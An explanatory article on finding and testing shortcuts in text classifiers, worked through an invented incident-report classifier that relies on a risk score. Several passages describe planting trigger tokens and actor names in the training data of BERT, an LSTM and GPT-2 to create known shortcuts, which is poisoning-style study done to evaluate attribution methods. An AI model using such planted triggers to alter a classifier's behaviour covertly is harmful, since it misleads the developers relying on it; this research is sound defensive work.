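# Debugging text classifiers that rely on a score instead of reading the text

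## How a text classifier comes to read a score instead of the text

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories. Spam filters sort email, for example, and moderation systems sort comments. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (the weights). A developer collects examples, attaches the correct answer (the label) to each one, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's answers agree with the labels.

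For each training example, the network outputs a probability for every label. A loss function compares these probabilities with the correct label and produces a single number, the loss, which is high when the network gave the correct label a low probability. Training then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of general text, such as BERT or RoBERTa, two older and much-studied models. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own task.

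The training procedure contains no description of the task. The loss depends only on the labels, so any property of the input that predicts them can lower it, whether or not a person would accept that property as a reason. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta give the example of the name "Spielberg", which often appears in favourable film reviews although it expresses no opinion. A network that relies on the name has learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is at most part of what the developer meant the classifier to judge.

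Researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that every correlation between a label and a single input feature is spurious, because meaning in language comes from how words combine. Eisenstein, in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examined that claim with a toy grammar and found three conditions that can produce such correlations. A developer debugging a classifier can leave the dispute open and ask whether the classifier's decision should rest on the score.

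### Why the usual test misses it

Before using a classifier, a developer measures its accuracy on a test set of examples held back from training. This can detect a network that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because developers usually make the test set by splitting one collection at random. The cue then predicts the label equally well in both parts.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures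 (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and a network using any of them would have passed the original test. More test pictures from the same source would not have shown which rule it had learned, since all three give the same answers on those pictures.

Psychologists found the same problem in a horse called Clever Hans, who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1904 a German commission of 13 people found no trick in it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with and without the questioner in view. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He had been stopping when he saw small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture. Watching more ordinary performances might not have revealed this, because Hans could see the questioner in them.

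### Incident reports with a risk score

The following case and its figures are invented. An organisation with many sites wants to classify incident reports as urgent or not urgent. Each input starts with a line "Risk score:" and a number from 0 to 100 from an older system, followed by a report written by a member of staff. The older system also uses information that is not in the report, such as earlier accidents at the site. The developer has 10,000 reports for training and 2,000 for testing, 30% of them urgent. After fine-tuning, the network classifies 92% of the test reports correctly, or 1,840 of the 2,000. Always answering "not urgent" would be right 70% of the time, so the network has clearly learned something, but the accuracy doesn't show what it learned.

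The classifier may have learned a score-based rule, which compares one number in the input with a threshold, such as "urgent if the score is 70 or more". A network that follows such a rule can ignore everything below the first line. Or the classifier may have learned to weigh what the report describes, as the developer hoped. The difference shows in conflict cases, examples in which the score points to one label but the other is correct. One example is a report of a gas smell in an occupied building, which is urgent but has a risk score of 15. Another is a report of a broken vending machine at a site with a terrible record, which is not urgent but has a score of 88. The score-based rule gets every conflict case wrong by definition. But if conflict cases are rare in the training data, they are just as rare in a test set from the same source, so a classifier can fail on all of them and still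 have good average accuracy.

The risk score is a more awkward shortcut than "Spielberg" because part of it is good evidence. Site history may be relevant to urgency, and nobody can recover it from the report. Similarly, a rating such as "7/10" in a film review is the reviewer's own verdict, but a network that relies only on the rating is not the prose classifier the developer wanted.

### Why training settles on the score

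A model small enough to work out by hand shows how a classifier comes to rely on the score. Suppose there are two classes of equal size, and that each example has a score cue and a text cue, each pointing to one of the classes. The score cue is right 91% of the time, and the text cue, which stands for whatever a reader could gather from the report, is right 86% of the time. Their errors are independent within each class, so the text cue is no more or less likely to be wrong when the score cue is wrong. The model codes each cue as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight, adds the two products and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function. Both weights start at zero.

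With cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, the pull of training on a cue's weight is an average over all examples. Each example contributes the probability the model currently gives the wrong label, counted as positive if the cue is right on that example and negative if it is wrong. At the start, the model gives every label a probability of one half. The text cue is right on 86% of examples and wrong on 14%, a net of 0.72, so the initial pull on its weight is 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36. The score has a net of 0.82, so its initial pull is only slightly larger, at 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41.

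If training fits the score first, the model gives 91% probability to whichever label the score indicates. The wrong label then gets a probability of 0.09 on the 91% of examples where the score is right and 0.91 on the other 9%, for an average of 0.91 × 0.09 + 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.164. Since the errors are independent, the text cue keeps its net 0.72 in both groups, and the pull on its weight is now 0.72 × 0.164 = 0.12. This is a third of its starting value, although the text is just as informative. With a score that is right 99% of the time, the average drops to about 0.02 and the pull to 0.014, roughly a twenty-fifth of the starting value. In both versions, half of the remaining pull comes from the examples where the score is wrong, which make up 9% of the data in the first and 1% in the second.

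So far the model has received the text cue ready-made, but a real network has to learn to extract it from the text. Staff can describe a gas leak in a hundred ways, and the urgency of a report may depend on a negation or on a detail three sentences later, whereas the score appears in the same place in every input. Shrinking the text cue's signal to a quarter, so that it enters as ±0.25, is a crude way to model this difficulty. The initial pull on the text weight falls from 0.36 to 0.09. Because that weight also multiplies a signal a quarter of the size, each training step initially changes the output through the text weight by only a sixteenth as much as before. The model fits the score long before the text weight has grown much, and the pull on the text weight then drops further, to about 0.03. If the developer stops after a few passes through the data, as is common in fine-tuning, the text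 weight may hardly have moved.

The pull never reaches zero here, and with enough steps a logistic model would give both cues their proper weights. The calculation therefore shows only a delay, which can become permanent if training stops early. Even with the proper weights, the model would make the same decisions. When the two cues disagree, the score is right 62% of the time, so the fully trained model still follows the score in every disagreement and its accuracy stays at 91%. Reading the text would change only its confidence. The text can overrule the score only when a particular report carries much stronger evidence than the average one, and to use that evidence the network has to tell strong reports from weak ones.

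### From gradient starvation to availability

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, used the term "gradient starvation" for when one cue cuts off the training signal for another, so that the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning others that are rarer but equally informative. Their proofs needed strong assumptions, including that a straight boundary can separate the classes.

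*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the analysis and added a simple experiment. A network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could divide the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the groups, and the network then used only horizontal position. Training longer, switching to the optimiser Adam, or adding weight decay or dropout (two standard ways to discourage over-reliance on the training data) did not restore the curved boundary. The effect is more severe than in the sum above because the easy cue now separated the training data perfectly, leaving almost no loss to drive further learning.

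Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) help explain why a network fits one cue first. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, they distinguish predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They generated artificial data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was at best equally reliable, then amplified the shortcut's signal. With enough amplification, networks preferred the shortcut even when it was less reliable. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the amplification of the core feature, deeper networks showed more of this bias than shallow ones. Linear models, which include the logistic sum, showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The hand calculation therefore probably understates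 the problem in a deep network. The invented risk score is also both more reliable than the text cue and far easier to extract.

Linear networks can also rely on a shortcut if it holds in most of the training examples. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed this case in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a network's outputs change during training. Features shared by larger clusters of examples are learned faster, and they still have more influence on the output after training converges. The cause here is the number of examples that fit the shortcut, whereas Hermann and colleagues varied how easy the shortcut was to extract. A classifier trained on incident reports with few conflict cases would be subject to both effects.

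Most of these experiments used images or synthetic points. For text, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, studied a Chinese dataset of 238,766 training examples in which the classifier must decide whether two questions match. They called a word biased if it occurred in at least three examples and at least 80% of those had the same label. For example, the word for "handy" appeared in 35 examples, 33 of them with one label. The models BERT, RoBERTa and ERNIE all learned the examples with biased words faster than the rest. They then used an attribution method, which estimates how much each word in an input influences the prediction. At prediction time, a biased word ranked among the four most influential words about 80% of the time on two test sets and 68% on a third.

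However, a network does not necessarily use a cue just because the cue is predictive in the data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It searched the training data for surface patterns associated with a label, then edited them out of individual examples to see whether the prediction changed. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six, while the same search on sentiment classifiers confirmed none. Networks trained on the same data can rely on different shortcuts, so the developer of the incident classifier cannot prove that it uses the risk score just by showing that the score correlates with urgency.

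Geirhos and colleagues doubted that more data would solve the problem, noting that very large datasets still contain shortcuts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more exact answer by treating training as compression. A learner minimises the length of its rule's description plus the length of the information needed to correct the labels that the rule predicts badly. The first length is fixed for a given rule, while the second grows with the number of examples. A simple rule therefore gives the shortest total on a small dataset, and a complex but more accurate rule takes over once there are enough examples for its accuracy to make up for its longer description. They tested this on handwritten digits whose colour partly gave away the label, and the networks switched features in the order the theory predicted.

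In the two-cue model above, adding the text cue to the score saves about 0.15 bits per example, or about 1,500 bits over 10,000 examples. With the 99% score, the saving shrinks to under 200 bits. To be worth learning, a rule for reading incident reports would have to take fewer bits than that to encode. A language model already trained on English presumably encodes much of such a rule, which is one reason not to take the figure literally. Still, the better the score, the more examples it takes before the text is worth learning.

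The theory also implies that extra data of the same kind never helps if the shortcut and the intended feature agree on every training example, because switching to the intended feature then saves nothing. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a dataset that Shah and colleagues built in 2020. Each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, a 0 always with a car and a 1 always with a truck. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, so swapping the photograph didn't change their predictions. Larger networks and ensembles didn't use the photograph either.

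### Contests between features of text

When two features predict the labels equally well, which one a classifier learns depends on the features and the network. A 2026 study of feature strength measured this for text, mostly on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In its simplest example, the training data contain only Spanish code, which gets one label, and English prose, which gets the other. A classifier can separate them perfectly by language or by the presence of code. Testing on the missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code, showed that the classifier had learned to use language.

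The study ran the same design over 37 features, from all capitals and hedging to medical subject matter and lying. Of the 666 pairs, 663 allowed a valid set of four combinations. Training on each pair in both arrangements (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose) made 1,326 contests. One language model wrote the passages and another checked that they had the intended features. The study ran the contests with both fine-tuning and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations while the model stays unchanged.

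The outcomes were surprisingly consistent. The author gave each feature a single number, its strength, chosen so that the difference between two features' strengths would match the margin by which one beat the other, as in chess ratings. To check these strengths, the author refitted them with one pair left out and predicted the winner of that pair, correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third in 98.4% of triplets under fine-tuning. This consistency suggests that the winning shortcut is seldom an accident of one dataset. However, the fine-tuning and probe rankings agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

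Features that run through the whole passage, such as language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters), ranked near the top. Lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim), harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one test of emotional tone against lying, the fine-tuned model classified a flat-toned passage by its tone with odds of roughly 270 to 1, although every sentence in it was false. On a model with 27 billion parameters, harmfulness became more competitive, and the other weak features gained less. A classifier needs more than the surface of the text to judge that a statement is false or that an incident is urgent.

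None of the 37 features was a numeric score. The closest were short fixed marks, such as a planted random string or a set opening sentence. Fine-tuned models relied on many of these far more than the marks' strength in the model's activations would suggest, possibly because attention, the part of the network that picks out relevant words, can find a mark anywhere in the text. A classifier could plausibly rely heavily on a "Risk score:" line too, but the contests didn't test this. The contests also paired features that agreed perfectly in training, whereas the risk score conflicts with the text in some training examples. Those examples give the classifier some reason to use the text.

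The author acknowledges several weaknesses. An automated research system ran most of the experiments to a human's design, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author worries most about the pipeline that generated the passages, which was only spot-checked. The author estimates that at least one of the conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong, but that the overall story has about an 80% chance of being right. The broad ranking of features largely reappeared in four other language models and deserves more trust than the place of any single feature in it. The results are least trustworthy where two features were nearly equal in strength. In those cases, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs collapsed into giving the same label to almost every input, and retraining on identical data sometimes changed which feature won.

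## Finding the part of the input the classifier relies on

The risk score is easy to suspect because it has its own line in the input. Often, though, a developer knows only that the classifier does well on its test set and fails in unexpected cases. To find the part of the input it relies on, it makes sense to start with methods that need only a spreadsheet of predictions and leave until last those that need access to the network's weights and a lot of computing.

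### Reading the errors

The incident classifier gets 160 of the 2,000 test reports wrong, few enough for one person to read in a day or two. Putting the risk score next to each error helps show whether the classifier relies on it. The rule "urgent if the score is 70 or more" would get 180 test reports wrong: 90 urgent ones with scores below 70 and 90 non-urgent ones with scores of 70 or more. These conflict cases make up 9% of the test set, so if the classifier's errors had nothing to do with the score, about 14 of the 160 would be conflict cases. If well over a hundred are, the developer has reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the score. It cannot be following this rule exactly, though, because with only 160 errors it must get at least 20 conflict cases right.

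Ravuru and Srivastava use a more formal version of this check as a screen. For the incident reports, it would compare how often the classifier wrongly answers "urgent" on the 90 non-urgent reports with high scores and on the 1,310 with low scores. A large gap is suspicious but could have other causes. A two-line report about "that smell again" could mislead both the older scoring system and a careful reader, so a classifier that didn't use the score might also get it wrong. Some of the apparent errors may also be labeling mistakes. If the test set has no conflict cases, it has no such errors to examine.

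### Testing which features go with which label

The next step is to count how often each word or field occurs with each label. The usual measure is the odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, and the odds ratio divides the odds when a feature is present by the odds when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means no association. The test reports give these counts:

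| | Score 70 or more | Score below 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 510 | 90 |
| Not urgent | 90 | 1,310 |

With a high score, the odds that a report is urgent are 510 to 90, or 5.67. With a low score, they are 90 to 1,310, or 0.069. The odds ratio is 5.67 / 0.069, or about 82, which is far larger than is usual for a single word. Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of only 2.86 between the word "never" and the label "contradiction" in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs.

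A developer with no particular feature in mind would compute the ratio for every word, field and formatting pattern in the data. Some of these thousands of candidates will look predictive by chance, so the promising ones need a second test on examples that weren't used to choose them. A threshold chosen by trying every cut-off from 0 to 100 and keeping the best needs the same test, because the data used to choose it will overstate the association.

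Another quick method is to fit a logistic regression to word counts and sort the words by weight. Wang and Culotta did this with film reviews, and the actor's name "seagal" received a larger negative weight than "failure". To separate genuine sentiment words from spurious ones, they compared sentences that had similar wording around a different word. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive review and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. Sentences containing "under the direction of spielberg" and "under the direction of kevin" were both positive, which suggests that "spielberg" is spurious. A small classifier trained on such comparisons, with 200 to 300 words labelled by hand, distinguished spurious words from genuine ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.66 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

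Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison of BERT and RoBERTa showed that an association in the data doesn't prove that a network uses it. Replacing the correct labels in the table with the classifier's predictions doesn't solve the problem, because a network that read only the report, and not the score, would produce the same table and the same ratio if it got all 2,000 labels right.

### How attribution methods score each word

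A network converts each word (or piece of a word, called a token) into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and many attribution methods work on these vectors. Let xᵢ be the vector for word i, and f(x) the network's output for a label before it is converted into a probability. For each number in xᵢ, the gradient gᵢ gives how much f(x) changes when that number changes slightly. This gradient is taken with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed, whereas training takes it with respect to the weights.

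The simplest score is the length of that gradient, its L2 norm:

influence of word i = ‖gᵢ‖ = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + …)

This measure has no sign, so it can show that a word is important but not which label the word favours. A signed alternative is gradient times input, the dot product gᵢ · xᵢ.

Both can fail when the network is very confident. Suppose a classifier's probability for "urgent" is the logistic function of 10s, where s is 1 if the report has a high score and 0 if the score line is missing. At s = 1, the probability is 0.99995 and its slope with respect to s is about 0.0005. The small gradient makes the score look unimportant, but removing the score would lower the probability to 0.5.

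Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b, an input that stands for "no information", to the real input, in m steps:

influence of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) × [sum over k = 1 to m of gᵢ at the point b + (k/m)(x − b)]

In the example, with s = 0 as the baseline, the average slope is 0.5, which equals the drop in probability. The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline, and text has no natural equivalent of a blank picture.

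LIME needs no gradients. It hides random subsets of the words, records the classifier's probability p(z) for each damaged version z, and fits a linear model to the results by choosing the weights w that minimise

sum over z of π(z) × [p(z) − w₀ − w₁z₁ − … − wₙzₙ]²

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and π(z) gives more weight to versions closer to the original. The fitted wᵢ is the influence of word i.

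These methods can disagree badly. When BERT classified one sentence from a film review, the gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score of any word, LIME and gradient times input both gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on famous names could have found support for either answer.

### Planting a shortcut to test the methods

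Finding out which method to believe requires a classifier whose shortcut is already known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues at Google built such classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They added synthetic examples to three datasets, enlarging each by 20%: SST2 (film-review sentences of about 20 tokens), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic). Each synthetic example was a real text with invented tokens inserted, and those tokens alone determined its label.

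The team planted three kinds of shortcut: a single token that decided the label, a token that decided it only if another special token was also present, and a pair of tokens that decided it by their order. The last two resemble a rating such as "3 out of 10", where neither number means much alone and the order matters.

They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. After training on the mixed data, BERT and an LSTM (an older type of network) got at least 99.7% right on test texts whose labels followed the planted tokens. The same networks trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the usual test would not have revealed the shortcut.

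A good method should now rank the planted tokens first. Precision is the share of the top places that they occupy: the top place for a one-token shortcut, the top two for the others. For BERT the results were as follows, each cell giving SST2, IMDB and Toxicity in that order:

| Method | Single token | Token with context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
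| Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.38 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.41 / 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline, on probabilities | 0.81 / 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.31 / 0.37 | 0.10 / 0.14 / 0.12 |
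| LIME, 3,000 damaged versions | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |

The gradient norm, the crudest method, was easily the best on BERT, but on the LSTM it scored only about 0.5 on two-token shortcuts. Gradient times input was nearly useless on BERT but perfect on single-token shortcuts on the LSTM. These differences would be hard to predict from the formulas, and a method that works on single tokens can still fail on a shortcut that spans several tokens, as a rating can.

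The settings matter as much as the method. The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce several hundred numbers to one. A gradient of (3, −3) has an L2 norm of 4.2 and a mean of zero, so averaging cancels out the evidence. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12 to 13% of the time. A developer who averaged the gradients might well have concluded that the classifier didn't rely on a shortcut.

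Another setting is whether to measure the output before or after its conversion into a probability p. The conversion multiplies all the words' gradients by the same factor, p(1 − p), so it cannot change their ranking by gradient norm. In integrated gradients, the factor varies along the path and can change the ranking. Using probabilities cut integrated gradients' precision on Toxicity's single token from 0.69 to 0.28, even with the better baseline. LIME's results depend on what replaces a hidden word. The "unknown word" token mostly worked better than the mask token, perhaps because the mask token isn't used when fine-tuning BERT.

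All the figures come from single training runs on English texts with two labels, and the planted cues were fixed tokens. A score-based rule differs because it treats "71" and "94" as the same cue. To adapt the protocol, the developer of the incident classifier could add 2,000 synthetic reports with an invented field, such as a reference number that makes the label "urgent" whenever it exceeds 50. The developer could then train a copy of the network on the combined data and see which attribution method finds the field.

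Even a faithful highlight on "88" doesn't show what the threshold is or whether a frightening report could outweigh the number. Low attribution scores on the words of the report also don't prove that the classifier ignores them. If the risk score contributes 0.5 and fifty words contribute 0.02 each, the risk score ranks far above any single word, although the words contribute twice as much in total.

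### Attribution on larger language models

The gradient norm's success on BERT may not carry over to larger, newer models. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families. Each prompt contained at least ten worked examples, and all but one of them fitted two rules. For example, "aa" becoming "aaaa" could mean "add two letters" or "double the letters", and only "vvv" becoming "vvvvv" showed that the rule was to add two. A faithful attribution method should have ranked that example near the top whenever the model answered correctly.

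The gradient norm often beat integrated gradients again, but no method worked reliably across tasks and models, and the gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models. Erasing one example at a time did best overall, which is unsurprising because the puzzle has no definite answer without the decisive example. The task is quite different from sorting reports, but the results are a good reason not to trust a single method on a new model.

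More recent comparisons also find that the older methods do poorly, though these comparisons usually come from people promoting a new one. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports low or even negative faithfulness scores for integrated gradients and attention-based methods on several language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found that, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every competing method got much worse on IMDB reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words. Each paper's own method scored best. If the IMDB result is right, attribution should be better at exposing a classifier's reliance on a risk score than at showing that it reads the report.

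*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that noise can build up when attribution has to cover each step of generating a text, one token at a time. This matters less for a classifier that answers with a single label token, because it has only one step.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes calling an attribution faithful if it predicts what happens when someone changes the input, and if training prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. Gradient methods fail the first condition because they estimate the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector, not the effect of replacing the whole word. Methods that hide words fail the second because the model may never have seen text with missing words.

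*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of actual changes to 116 features inside a model, not to input words. Scores from SHAP, which is related to LIME, and from integrated gradients correlated only weakly with the size of each feature's effect, at 0.26 to 0.28. Neither method predicted the direction of the effect better than chance.

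Attribution can still help find parts of the input that a classifier may be relying on. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found that it could effectively detect biased predictions in hate-speech classifiers, including ones built on decoder-only models, the design behind most current chatbots. It was unreliable for choosing the fairest of several classifiers. By the same reasoning, a developer choosing between two versions of the incident classifier shouldn't prefer one because its highlights fall less often on the score.

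### The smallest edit that flips a prediction

Highlights don't show what change to the input would make the classifier give a different answer. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, built a system that searches for such a change. It found the film-review shortcut without being set up to look for ratings.

The classifier was RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on IMDB reviews to 95.9% accuracy. The editor was a second language model, T5, trained on the same reviews. The researchers hid the 20 to 55% of tokens with the largest gradient norms in each review, put the label in front, and had T5 fill the gaps. T5 thus learned which words suit a positive or a negative review.

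To explain a prediction, the system again hides the most influential tokens, but now puts the opposite label in front of the text. The editor generates 15 versions of the missing text, and the classifier labels each one. The system uses binary search to find the smallest share of hidden tokens, from 0 to 55%, that still flips the prediction. If no version flips it, the system searches again from the three most promising candidates, for up to three rounds. It found an edit that flipped the prediction for all 5,000 test reviews, changing 17 to 19% of the words on average.

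One review praised a film set in the Second World War for its "outstanding acting" and the depth of its characters, and ended with "7/10". When the system changed only the rating, to "4/10", the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative.

A single review could be a fluke, so the researchers selected the 902 edits that had changed no more than 5% of a review. For each token they divided its share of all removals by its share of the original text, did the same for insertions, and ignored tokens that occurred fewer than ten times. The highest ratios belonged to these tokens:

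| Prediction changed | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| From negative to positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| From positive to negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Numbers are prominent in the table, and they change in the direction one would expect if the classifier followed the rating. But the table also contains many ordinary opinion words, so the classifier clearly used some of the text, at least in reviews where those words were the easiest thing to change. The 902 reviews are the 18% with the shortest edits, chosen because a simple shortcut would show up there. They can't be used to measure how often the rating decides a prediction. That requires a test that changes the rating systematically.

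The search is slow, at about 15 seconds per review, and doesn't guarantee the smallest possible edit. The edit it finds may also be only one of several explanations. When people edited some of the same reviews to reverse their meaning, the system changed only about 30% of the words they did. Still, unlike a highlight, each edit it finds is an actual change to the input that affects the prediction.

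### Extracting rules from the whole dataset

Edits and highlights cover one text at a time, so someone still has to notice patterns across texts. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) automates that step by returning a list of rules such as "because he's → negative".

The method first collects every phrase that occurs often enough in the training data. For full-length film reviews that meant phrases of 4 to 10 tokens with at least 20 occurrences. It then measures how closely each phrase s goes with each prediction y of the classifier, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

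NPMI = log[P(y given s) / P(y)] / (−log P(s and y))

NPMI (normalized pointwise mutual information) is 0 if a phrase and a label are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The last step inserts each remaining phrase into neutral contexts, which are texts on which the classifier is nearly undecided. If the average probability of the label is then above 0.7, the phrase becomes a rule. For BERT on the film reviews, the NPMI filter reduced 350 frequent phrases to 228, and the insertion test reduced those to 154. On SST2, the number fell from 125 to 17.

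Zhang and colleagues planted phrases in four datasets to test whether the method would find them. When 80% of the training texts contained a planted phrase and 90% of those had the same label, the method found all the phrases in three datasets and 62% in SST2. When only 20% of the texts contained a planted phrase and 60% of those had the same label, it found between 0% and 38%. The method may have missed some phrases because the classifier hadn't learned them, since a phrase that matches the label only 60% of the time does little to improve its predictions.

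The insertion test is better than correlation, but it produces strange sentences ("while because he's laughing at the movie, terrance and phillip cuss…"), and a classifier may behave differently on garbled text than on real reviews. The method also can't determine whether a rule is legitimate, so four machine-learning developers judged that by hand. They agreed completely on one dataset, but no better than chance on the LSTM's rules for SST2, many of which were fragments like "n't → negative".

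Phrase rules would be hard to interpret on the incident reports because they would treat each score as a separate phrase. The words "Risk score:" occur in every report, so they carry no information about the label and have an NPMI of 0. If the scores are spread evenly, each number occurs in about 100 of the 10,000 training reports. The method might then return "Risk score: 88 → urgent", "Risk score: 91 → urgent" and so on, and a person would have to work out that one threshold explains them all. A developer who suspects a numeric field can group its values into bands before the search.

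### Looking at the attention heads

The most laborious option is to trace the shortcut through the network. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they fine-tuned to classify two-sentence excerpts from IMDB reviews. As shortcuts, they planted one actor's name only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. With the names in only 0.3% of the training data, putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative reviews cut it from 70% to 33%.

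The researchers used path patching to find the components responsible for the shortcut. They ran the network on a review containing the shortcut name, then on the same review with a neutral name of equal length. They then repeated the first run, but replaced one component's output with its output from the second. If this sharply changed the gap between the outputs for the two labels, that component was one of those responsible.

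Most of the direct effect came from a few attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and these moved it from the name to the position where the network gives its answer. Earlier layers had already attached the relevant associations to the name. To test this, the researchers ran positive reviews with a neutral name and replaced only the activity along this route with the activity produced by the "negative" actor's name. Accuracy fell by 11 points, compared with 19.5 when the reviews contained the actor's name, so the route accounts for a little over half of the effect. The researchers describe the heads as making a premature decision, before the network has processed the whole review.

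They used this to build an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution. For each important head, it multiplies the attention the head pays to a token by how strongly the information there favours one label over the other, then adds up the results. It needs one pass through the network, while LIME needs a thousand or more. It matched LIME on one measure of telling planted names from random ones and beat it on another. Integrated gradients came last.

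They also tried all three methods on reviews without planted names. One of these complained about the acting in a vampire film and ended "Rating: 4/10". The new method gave its highest score to the "10", LIME to "vampire" and integrated gradients to "annoy". Nobody changed the rating in that review to see whether the prediction moved, so it is unclear whether this GPT-2 was using the rating as a shortcut. If it wasn't, LIME and integrated gradients were right to score other words higher.

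The new method also has a known weakness. A network that reads a sentence properly may collect its conclusion at the final full stop, and the method would then highlight the full stop. Path patching can only trace a cue that somebody already suspects, and it needs a neutral replacement for that cue. Actors' names are easy to replace this way, but a risk score has no neutral replacement because every number from 0 to 100 falls on one side of the threshold or the other.

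## Changing the score and the text to see which one moves the prediction

A developer who suspects that the incident classifier relies on the risk score can change one part of some reports, keep the rest fixed, and run the classifier on them again. This is called an intervention. Unlike path patching, it doesn't need a neutral replacement for the score, because the developer wants a new score that favors the opposite prediction.

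### The paired test

The test edits each report in two ways, changing the score in one version and the text in the other:

1. Draw 500 reports at random from the test set and record the classifier's prediction for each.
2. Keep the text and move the score to the other side of 70. Take the new number from a real report on that side, so that the edited scores are ordinary ones.
3. Put the original score back and replace the text with that of another report, chosen at random from those with the opposite label.
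4. For each kind of edit, count the flips, which are the reports whose new prediction differs from the first one. It doesn't matter here whether the first prediction was correct.

A classifier that followed the score-based rule exactly would flip its prediction on every report in step 2 and on none in step 3. One that used only the text would flip on none in step 2 and on nearly all in step 3.

For the incident classifier, changing the score flips 460 of the 500 predictions, or 92%. The 95% confidence interval is 0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or about 90 to 94%. Replacing the text flips 25 predictions, or 5%, with an interval of about 3 to 7%. Every report gets both edits, so even if all 25 text flips occurred in reports that also flipped with the score, there are at least 435 reports in which a new score changed the prediction and a text with the opposite label did not.

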